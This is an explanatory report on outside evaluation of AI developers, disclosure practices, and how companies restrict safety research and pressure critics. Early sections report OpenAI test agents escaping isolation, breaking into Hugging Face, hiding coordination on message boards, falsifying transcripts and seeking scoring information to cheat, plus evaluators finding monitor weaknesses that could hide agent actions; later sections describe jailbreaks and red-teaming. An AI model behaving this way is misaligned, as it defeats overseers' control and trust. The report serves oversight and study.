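The terms outside evaluators work under haven't improved steadily. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence than evaluators had received before. By June, METR again needed OpenAI's approval to publish. Evaluators and developers negotiate new terms for each project, and the developer can always decline to take part.

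### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three researchers found and the terms on which OpenAI let them investigate. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined them on contract.

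They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, bringing the total to six days. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

| | Open to the investigators | Closed to them or outside the agreed scope |
|---|---|---|
| Records | About 1,300 agent transcripts with raw reasoning, and 1.2 million message-board entries | Direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to request each dataset |
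| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5 per cent of the agents involved | The internal model that ran about 95 per cent, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July | Unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July |
| Questions | Seven, about the agents' instructions, actions, reasoning, cooperation and concealment | How training produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a pattern, how well safeguards worked, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs |

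OpenAI chose the dates and requested one of the seven questions, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The answer was partly convenient for OpenAI, because an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the test's target programs were impossible to attack in the intended way, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. The question was still sensible, and the answer could help other developers avoid the same mistake.

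The investigators' most useful work may have been checking whether OpenAI had shown them enough. By their second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. They took a random sample of the agents' messages, found 15 about the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

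OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts it had selected with a simple, transparent search. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and thought they had identified the source of six more. An auditor could find the evaluation engineer's omitted test the same way, by taking a random sample from the company's internal test logs and checking whether each result reached the safety report.

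The records were too long for the three investigators to read in the time they had, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own model, even though copies of it had taken part in the attack. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Greenblatt later wrote that the model's output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

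### What OpenAI could change in the report

The investigators were always free to give a general description of the scope and terms of their work. Beyond that, OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. Their private report had included more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to quote 30 of these publicly, and they paraphrased some of the others.

They stated at the top of the report that, except where the text noted it, OpenAI had not removed anything important without agreeing how to describe the gap. This safeguard lets a company protect its secrets without letting it hide that something important is missing.

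OpenAI also suggested changes to the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators adopted some of them. They sent six drafts between 1 and 21 August. The investigators stood by their conclusions, but said in a footnote that they had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this had affected their judgement calls during editing. Any evaluator who depends on invitations faces the same pressure.

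It is hard to separate what the public learned from METR and what it learned from OpenAI. OpenAI published its own post-mortem on the same day, 26 August, and drew partly on METR's work. It had also revealed important facts earlier that month in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, including the message boards that agents had used since May. METR's agreed scope excluded those earlier message boards, so its report covered less about them than OpenAI had already disclosed.

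METR's report gave the public an outside account of the agents' motives. Most agents seemed to want information about how the test was scored rather than the answers. The investigators found at most six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though only in small experiments. This matters to anyone who plans to use such transcripts as evidence of what a model did.

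A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of the report, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the kind of access given to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. The comparison is fair, because the board can compel companies to produce evidence, while METR could only ask for it. METR also wanted a wider inquiry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thought a full inquiry would trace the behaviour to its causes in training and could take weeks or months.

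METR and Redwood accepted tighter terms for another project at OpenAI during the same weeks. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent a researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it.

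OpenAI had good reason to keep the full report private at first, because it would have shown agents and attackers how to avoid the monitor. The company later said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the patches.

### The promise of employee-like access

Sam Altman's September promise of employee-like access followed a similar pledge from Anthropic. Later that month, OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that it agreed in the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. OpenAI could meet that commitment while giving assessors much less access than Altman had promised.

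The four assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi noticed that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House accord but not Altman's pledge. These are the main terms, as OpenAI and the assessors described them:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | OpenAI selects the staff it may talk to and can withhold information for security, technical or commercial reasons |
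| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Not announced | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment, of monitoring, depends on agreeing its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
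| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not announced | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Employees have much broader access than this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team.

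Apollo's publication terms are better than METR's were in June. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

The terms are much worse for an employee who wants to warn an assessor. If someone whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. It also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, which may help readers, but by then the company may know who talked. After the autumn's dismissals, few employees will want to take that risk.

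OpenAI told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Requiring confirmation has some merit, because an employee's passing remark may be wrong. Developers also worry that assessors could carry secrets to rivals, according to CNA. These are stronger reasons to choose assessors carefully and limit where they take data than to require assessors to involve the company in a conversation that an employee wanted to keep private.

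Even if the engineer's company had signed the same four agreements, they would not cover her omitted test, because they concern how models behave and how developers train and monitor them, not whether models can help with biological weapons. According to thezvi, none of the four involves checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments either. An assessor with such a narrow task can do it well without seeing a company's most worrying result.

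Some governments have started to require outside access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires companies that sign it to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI audits (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and evaluators may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control. Apollo earns its income from such evaluations, but it is hard to see how anyone could check those claims without that access.

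### Researchers with no contract

Most people who test AI models have no separate agreement with the developer. They open an ordinary account and accept its terms of service, which usually forbid bypassing the model's safeguards, even though safety researchers often have to try to do so.

The developer's easiest response is to close the researcher's account, which it can do without going to court. The developer may not intend to silence anyone, since an automatic filter can easily mistake a researcher who asks fifty questions about nerve agents for someone planning to poison people. But a ban can end a project, and the researcher may have no effective way to appeal.

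Researchers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law that makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets victims sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the law, ruling that people who are entitled to see information don't break it merely by using that information for a forbidden purpose. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but it is unclear whether testing a model for dangerous answers would always qualify. A company can also still sue for breach of contract.

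The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, with an exemption for good-faith security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a further exemption for people who test generative AI for bias and other harmful output, partly because the obstacles they described came mostly from companies' terms of service, which a copyright exemption would not change.

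In 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, proposed that AI developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. The main objection is that malicious users would also claim to be researchers. The paper suggested letting independent reviewers, such as universities, decide who qualifies, and giving suspended researchers a proper appeal.

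A safe harbour can change a researcher's legal position as well as a company's practices. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies only to people who lack authorisation, so a company that authorises research in advance removes most of the basis for a claim under the Act. But the company can't bind prosecutors or other companies whose systems the research involves.

The April 2023 version of OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* offered much of the legal protection. OpenAI promised to treat research that followed the policy as authorised, not to bring claims under either law, and to waive any terms of service that would interfere with security research. It also promised not to sue over accidental, good-faith violations.

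The policy was written for security flaws such as a leak of users' data. A researcher who persuades a model to explain how to make a pathogen may not have found a "vulnerability" in that sense. OpenAI has dealt with some of these cases separately. In 2025 it offered $25,000 for a single prompt that defeated its biological safeguards. It chose the participants and had them sign confidentiality agreements, so they could help OpenAI fix a problem but couldn't warn the public if it was left unfixed.

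### How coordinated disclosure works

Security researchers have spent decades arguing with software companies over when to publish flaws. Most now accept coordinated disclosure, which usually goes as follows:

1. The finder confirms that the flaw is real, ideally with a second person checking the work.
2. The finder privately tells whoever can fix it, explaining the effect, the versions affected and how to reproduce the flaw.
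3. Both sides agree when the finder will publish.
4. The recipient repairs the flaw and warns others who are exposed to it.
5. The finder publishes, normally after the repair.

In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT would output pieces of its training data, including personal details, when asked to repeat a single word forever. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, after the 90 days that many security researchers allow for a fix. The deadline gave OpenAI time to act, but the company could not delay publication indefinitely by doing nothing.

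OpenAI's 2023 policy required researchers to keep a flaw confidential until the company's security team authorised its release. OpenAI aimed to give permission within 90 days, but a researcher who published after that without permission could lose the safe harbour. OpenAI also refused protection to anyone who reported a flaw under threat of full disclosure. A researcher who told the company they would publish in three months might have wondered whether that counted as a threat.

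OpenAI gives itself more freedom when it finds flaws in other people's software. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI reports these flaws privately and usually publishes them only with the software maker's consent, but in certain circumstances it may tell third parties or the public without that consent. OpenAI could reasonably offer outside researchers the same option if it ignores their reports.

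AI makes several of these steps harder. A trick that defeats one company's model often works on others, so a researcher may have to warn half a dozen developers, some of which have no obvious contact for safety flaws. A developer may be able to make the trick less reliable but not stop it, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security and include a safe harbour, and a central body to pass reports to every developer affected.

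### The cryptography statement of December 2026

The case for delaying publication is strongest when a flaw affects something many people depend on and nobody can repair it quickly. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are mathematical, so fixing them may mean replacing an algorithm in a huge number of systems.

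The companies had already told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They told the public that the weaknesses exist, that they aren't an immediate threat, and that they don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They withheld the names of the algorithms, the methods they had used, and the exact dates of their discoveries. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027.

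Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing the details put nobody at risk. Because Anthropic had published such results before, caution is a more believable explanation for its silence about methods in December.

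Outsiders can't check how serious the weaknesses are. A few days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, had called the recent discoveries a "significant threat", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. The two descriptions may both be right, since a threat can be significant without being immediate. But people who run a hospital or a bank have to decide how fast to replace their systems without knowing which description to give more weight.

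The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research (Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026)). The NSA did not immediately respond to questions. The companies argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and they appeared to be continuing the research. If the report is accurate, the government asked them to stop looking for flaws, a much greater restriction than delaying publication, because undiscovered flaws can't be reported to anyone.

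### Telling a justified delay from an indefinite one

Almost any developer that withholds a finding can say that it is being careful. A delay is easier to believe in if it meets these conditions:

- The developer admits that it is withholding something and holds back only details that could help someone do harm.
- It has told the people who can fix the problem, and they are working on it.
- A date or an event ends the delay, and anyone who wants to extend it has to give a reason.
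- Someone who doesn't benefit from the secrecy has seen the evidence and can object.
- People at risk know enough to protect themselves.

The cryptography announcement meets most of them. The public knows that a problem exists and that the remedy is to move to the newer standards, and the US government has seen the evidence. But the companies set no date for publishing the rest. They could promise to review the decision in mid-2027, when they expect to have moved their own systems. Many other organisations will still be exposed then, so the review might well lead to further delay, but the companies would have to explain it.

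It is harder to justify not saying when they made the discoveries. They say they told the government "promptly", but outsiders can't judge that without the dates. A date might reveal which model made the discovery, and so roughly how capable an attacker's model would need to be. If that is the concern, they could give the dates to an independent reviewer and publish only the number of days between each discovery and the report to the government.

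The engineer's company meets almost none of the conditions. It hasn't admitted that a result is missing, and it isn't withholding the result only until a repair is made or a deadline passes. Even if the test was faulty, the company could say that it had left out a disputed result and let an outside evaluator examine that result.

OpenAI had a good reason to keep its monitoring review secret in August, but that reason should weaken with time. Once an outsider has verified the patches, the company could publish most of the 61 pages, leaving out anything that would still help an agent escape its monitor.

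## How developers restrict research papers and put pressure on critics

An outside evaluator can negotiate publication terms before starting work, but a developer's own researchers usually need the company's permission to publish anything about their work. Developers can't veto what campaigners and watchdog groups publish, but they can use the courts to make criticism expensive.

### How a company reviews a paper

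More is publicly known about Google's process than about any other developer's. Researchers submit drafts to an internal system called PubApprove, according to VentureBeat (2020), and reviewers check them for problems such as trade secrets. In 2020 Google added a review for "sensitive topics". Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters report, says Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects, including bias in Google's own services, China, the oil industry and systems that recommend content.

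Reviewers can approve a draft, ask for changes or refuse permission. An author who objects can revise the paper, appeal to a senior manager, or remove the names of the company's staff so that outside co-authors can publish it. Resigning doesn't free an author to publish confidential results.

Companies have good reasons to review papers, such as catching errors, protecting users' personal data and keeping unrepaired security flaws out of print. But review biases the published research when a company decides whether to publish a result based on how it would affect the company's image. One way to check for this is to ask whether the reviewers would have demanded the same change to a flattering paper. If they make authors cite reassuring research but never worrying research, the company's publications will be too optimistic as a whole, even if every sentence in them is true.

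If the evaluation engineer wrote a paper about the omitted test, her company could probably refuse to let her publish it, because the result is confidential. She could still report the same facts to California's Attorney General, and publication reviewers can't take away that right.

### Papers that Google softened

Reuters found three papers from 2020 that Google's reviewers had asked authors to soften. One was about recommendation systems, such as the one that selects videos on YouTube. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide real challenges. Their draft had warned that the technology could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published version says instead that the technology can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The authors also removed every reference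 to Google's products.

In another of the papers, the authors toned down a reference to mistakes by Google Translate.

In the third, researchers showed that a language model could output personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After more than 100 emails with reviewers, the authors published the finding but removed a passage on how such leaks might break copyright or European privacy law. Google's lawyers had some reason to object, whether or not the passage was correct, since computer scientists aren't experts on European law and a plaintiff could have quoted them against their employer.

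Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained in an internal email about lawyers' changes to what appears to be the same paper. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reports that he compared the changes to "Big Brother stepping in" and said they played down the problems the researchers had found.

### Timnit Gebru's paper on language models

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. In the autumn of 2020, they and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. The paper reviewed earlier research on the energy needed to train large language models and on biases in training data too large for anyone to check.

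The authors submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October, and Google approved it the next day, according to Vice. In November an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of several Google authors, including Gebru's. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager a list of objections but told him to read the list to Gebru and not to send it.

Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once her team was ready. She also emailed an internal group for women, accusing the company of silencing marginalised people. The following night Kacholia rejected the offer and said Gebru's employment should end sooner than Gebru had proposed. Kacholia added that parts of the email to the women's group were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

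Google says Gebru resigned, and Gebru says Google fired her. Her account fits the emails better, because she had made a conditional offer to leave at a later date and Google ended her employment immediately.

Jeff Dean, then Google's head of research, defended the decision in an email reproduced in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He said the authors had allowed one day for a two-week review and had ignored research on more efficient models and on reducing bias. Gebru's supporters at Google answered with internal data showing that 41 per cent of reviews happened after the paper's deadline, so the company wasn't enforcing its rule strictly. Missing citations are a fair criticism, but reviewers normally ask authors to add them. Gebru had asked how she could revise the paper, and the conference's own reviewers later accepted it.

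Google restricted the paper, but its motive is less certain. Simonite could not establish who had decided against the paper or why. Gebru had also clashed with managers over diversity. Google said the managers withheld details of the feedback because they feared she would spread it around the company. Her dismissal may therefore have had several causes.

Google didn't prevent publication, because Bender didn't work there. The paper appeared in the conference proceedings in 2021, with Gebru among its authors and another listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" (Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* gives the full reference). If Gebru had complied with the order, readers might never have known that Google's own specialists shared these concerns. The dispute also brought the paper far more attention than a review of earlier research would normally get.

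### Margaret Mitchell's dismissal

After Gebru left, Mitchell used a script to search her work email for notes about incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her in February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, including by taking confidential documents out of its systems. Her lawyers said Google fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

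Both statements could be true. Mitchell was collecting evidence of mistreatment, which gave Google a reason to dismiss her that it might have applied to any employee. The engineer would face the same risk if she copied hundreds of test records to support her report. She would be safer noting where the records are and asking a lawyer which she may keep.

Google later told researchers that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Dean apologised for not handling Gebru's departure "with more sensitivity", but the new rules gave the people with a commercial interest in a paper more influence over it.

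### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The report was based on accounts from seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The company could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to the report as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). DeepMind replied that the rules avoided wasted work by telling researchers early on what they could publish, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year (Berkowitz).

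Delaying a paper about a better way to train models restricts competitors more than it restricts warnings, and might even slow the spread of dangerous abilities. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind also refused to publish some papers, including comparisons that made its Gemini models look bad. This is harder to defend, because a comparison that favours a rival reveals no more about Gemini's design than one that favours Gemini. If the unnamed scientists are right, DeepMind was stopping some findings because of their conclusions, although their account doesn't show how many concerned safety.

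### Tom Cunningham and OpenAI's economic research

Tom Cunningham, an economist who had studied how people use ChatGPT, left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message, he wrote that his team was torn between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. The underlying Wired report said that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that at least one other economist had left.

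OpenAI said it had hired a chief economist and widened its research on AI's benefits and effects on society. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wanted OpenAI to act as a responsible leader and take responsibility for outcomes. Governments planning for job losses need research describing the problem whether or not OpenAI has a solution, though a company can reasonably want to help solve it too.

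Cunningham, who now works at METR, hasn't publicly identified a finished paper that OpenAI stopped. His complaint is about the choice of research questions, and is hard to prove because there may be no rejected draft. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024, also wanted "more freedom to publish", as he wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He gave other reasons for leaving too, and still called OpenAI an exciting place to work.

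### Meta's lawyers and research on children

Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 9 September 2025 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Hidden Harms*, 2025). They were among six current and former employees who alleged that the company's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed safety research since 2021, when the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked internal documents. Most of their evidence concerned children using virtual reality headsets.

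Sattizahn (2025) writes in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* that lawyers reviewed Meta's sensitive studies at every stage. They called some studies too "risky" because of what Meta would learn from them, told him not to analyse data in ways that might make products look harmful, and told him which colleagues could see the results. Researchers who objected were told that they could avoid "negative outcomes" for themselves only by following legal advice.

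Sattizahn also says Meta ordered researchers to erase evidence of sexual harm to a child in Germany. Meta answered that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent. Sattizahn replies that the researchers hadn't interviewed the child or collected identifying details, and that the mother had consented. European privacy law can cover information about a child that comes from someone else, so Meta's lawyers may have had a real concern. But Meta could have removed anything that might identify the family and kept the finding.

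Meta denied that its lawyers edited results, and said it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Sattizahn says lawyers edited the results in nearly every report he published after Haugen's leak, and that the six whistleblowers carried out many of the studies Meta cited. The number of studies doesn't show whether Meta distorted its research, as he alleges. Earlier drafts with the lawyers' comments would be much better evidence. The six gave Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents.

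By their account, Meta softened some findings, deleted others and kept researchers from producing more. A letter from Senator Blackburn's office cites guidance telling researchers not to ask teenagers questions that might lead them to mention dieting or body image. If a developer limited its dangerous-capability tests in the same way, it would have no bad results to omit from its safety report, and an engineer would have no document to take to the Attorney General.

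### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI subpoenaed documents from The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, and from its only employee, Tyler Johnston. A process server came to Johnston's door in Oklahoma on 19 August 2025. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, a policy group with three full-time staff, which had worked on SB 53, California's frontier AI law. A sheriff's deputy served Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at home during dinner. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that at least seven non-profits had disclosed subpoenas by October.

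OpenAI issued subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, in its defence against Elon Musk. Musk had sued to stop OpenAI from becoming a conventional for-profit company and had offered $97.4 billion for its assets. The subpoenas mention Meta because, according to a court filing reported by Fortune (2025), Musk had asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to help finance the bid.

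Kwon published OpenAI's nine requests to Encode, which thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, transcribes. Their main subjects were:

| Documents requested from Encode | Connection with Musk's lawsuit |
|---|---|
| Musk's role in founding or funding Encode | Direct |
| Contacts with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Direct for Musk, less clear for the others |
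| Every source of funding, with amounts and dates | Would reveal money from Musk, but also unrelated donors |
| Everything on OpenAI's governance or structure | The subject of the lawsuit, but OpenAI has its own records |
| Everything on SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI | None apparent, except for any coordination with Musk |
| Musk's involvement in an open letter to OpenAI | Direct |
| Any bid to buy OpenAI | Direct, but Musk was a more obvious source |

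Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding groups that supported Musk's position, and whether they were working with its competitors. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, so asking about its links to Musk was reasonable. Calvin said there were none. Kwon also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, and that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. Lawyers do this in large lawsuits, but a three-person organisation has to hire a lawyer before it can negotiate. OpenAI also didn't need to see Encode's conversations with legislators to find out whether Musk had paid for them.

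Some OpenAI staff objected to the subpoenas. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he agreed Musk was out to get the company, but didn't want it to become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

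### What the court decided and what the subpoenas cost

Meta, which also wasn't a party to the lawsuit, asked the court to reject OpenAI's demand for its documents and argued that OpenAI should first seek them from Musk and his company xAI (Malay Mail (2025)). On 29 August a magistrate judge postponed further evidence-gathering about Musk's bid and Meta's role in it (Koenig (2025), *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The judge had earlier allowed questions on the subject, but reconsidered after seeing how much evidence OpenAI sought.

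That ruling didn't decide the dispute over the non-profits' subpoenas, and no court appears to have done so. Encode sent OpenAI a written objection and, according to Calvin, never got a reply. Kwon said that the two sides' lawyers had dealt with each other civilly, that Encode's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to respond to other requests, and that the period for gathering evidence was over. OpenAI had won the trial against Musk by May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026). It apparently won without the documents Encode had withheld, so it may never have needed them much, though that doesn't prove it meant to intimidate anyone.

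The costs fell mainly on the recipients. Calvin estimated that free legal help saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, but every insurer refused, and at least one explicitly cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. The Midas Project had brought in less than $75,000 the year before.

Both men kept criticising OpenAI after the subpoenas, and SB 53 became law. But Calvin didn't reveal the full demand until the governor had signed the bill, because he didn't want to distract from it.

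The greatest danger was to confidential sources. The Midas Project had interviewed former OpenAI employees in confidence for a report on the company, and full compliance would have given OpenAI records of those conversations. A former employee can refuse to sign a non-disparagement clause and still stay silent for fear that the company's lawyers will obtain a watchdog's emails. If the engineer wanted advice, she should start with her own lawyer, because those conversations are normally privileged.

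### What a subpoena can compel

In a US federal lawsuit, a party's lawyer can issue a subpoena without asking a judge. The subpoena can require people outside the lawsuit to testify or hand over documents they hold, but not to write new documents or answer a list of written questions. Encode therefore had no legal duty to tell OpenAI that it had nothing relevant, which Kwon suggested it could simply have done.

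A person who ignores a subpoena risks being held in contempt of court. But a recipient can object in writing to a demand for documents, usually within 14 days, and then need not produce the disputed ones unless a judge orders it. The recipient can also file a motion to quash, which asks a judge to cancel the subpoena. Judges can refuse, as one did in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Joseph Guy's Motion to Quash Subpoena and for Protective Order* (2026), an unrelated case about the federal disaster agency. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that fighting OpenAI's subpoenas would have been as expensive as complying.

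The recipient can object that a demand is irrelevant, is too burdensome or seeks privileged material. Advocacy groups can also invoke the First Amendment. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), a federal appeals court held that a party seeking a campaign's private strategy messages must show that they are highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere. Encode would have had a strong claim to that protection for its internal messages about SB 53, but a weaker one for its emails to legislators, because the ruling covered messages within a campaign's core group.

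Anonymous critics also face the risk that someone will demand their identity from the company that hosts their accounts, and they can object only if they learn of the demand in time. In October 2025, a person with anonymous Facebook and Instagram accounts asked a court to cancel summonses that might have led Meta to identify them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion to Quash* (2025).

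### Why laws against silencing lawsuits don't help

A lawsuit meant to punish someone for speaking publicly is called a SLAPP, short for "strategic lawsuit against public participation". California lets the target ask a judge to dismiss the case early. The plaintiff must then show that its case is plausible, and if it can't, it usually has to pay the target's legal fees. This could protect a former employee if a developer sued them for defamation over criticism of its safety work. It would help less if the developer sued for breach of a confidentiality agreement, since the signed contract might be enough to make the case plausible.

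The law offered Encode and The Midas Project little help because OpenAI hadn't sued them, so there was no claim for a judge to dismiss. If they had sued OpenAI for misusing its subpoenas, OpenAI could probably have invoked the same law against them, because California courts treat steps in a lawsuit as protected activity. Federal judges can make a party pay for imposing an undue burden with a subpoena, but the recipient must first pay a lawyer to request this. Legislators could reduce that financial risk by guaranteeing legal fees to any outsider who defeats a subpoena for records of their public advocacy.

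## How the United States government has restricted AI safety findings and statements

Like companies, governments test AI models and can withhold bad results from the public. US officials left a finished 2024 test report unpublished and, in 2026, reportedly ordered the main federal testing centre to stop publishing its model assessments. The Pentagon also blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over limits on how the military could use the company's models.

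### The unpublished report of 2024

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, ran a pilot programme in 2024 to assess the risks of AI systems. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) gives the organisers' account. NIST and the non-profit Humane Intelligence first held an online round open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 people who enrolled tried to make three language models misbehave, for instance by getting a meal planner to give harmful advice.

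Humane Intelligence then chose testers from the 30 highest scorers for an exercise at a security conference in October 2024. Four companies had applied to have their products tested. The testers worked in two teams and tried to make the products fail in six categories of risk. They also judged how useful AI 600-1, NIST's list of AI risks, was as a guide to testing.

The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises a WIRED investigation of the exercise. It reports that about 40 participants tested Meta's Llama model, Anote's platform for building AI models, Synthesia's avatar generator and Robust Intelligence's security system. They found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards. Llama, for example, would share information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

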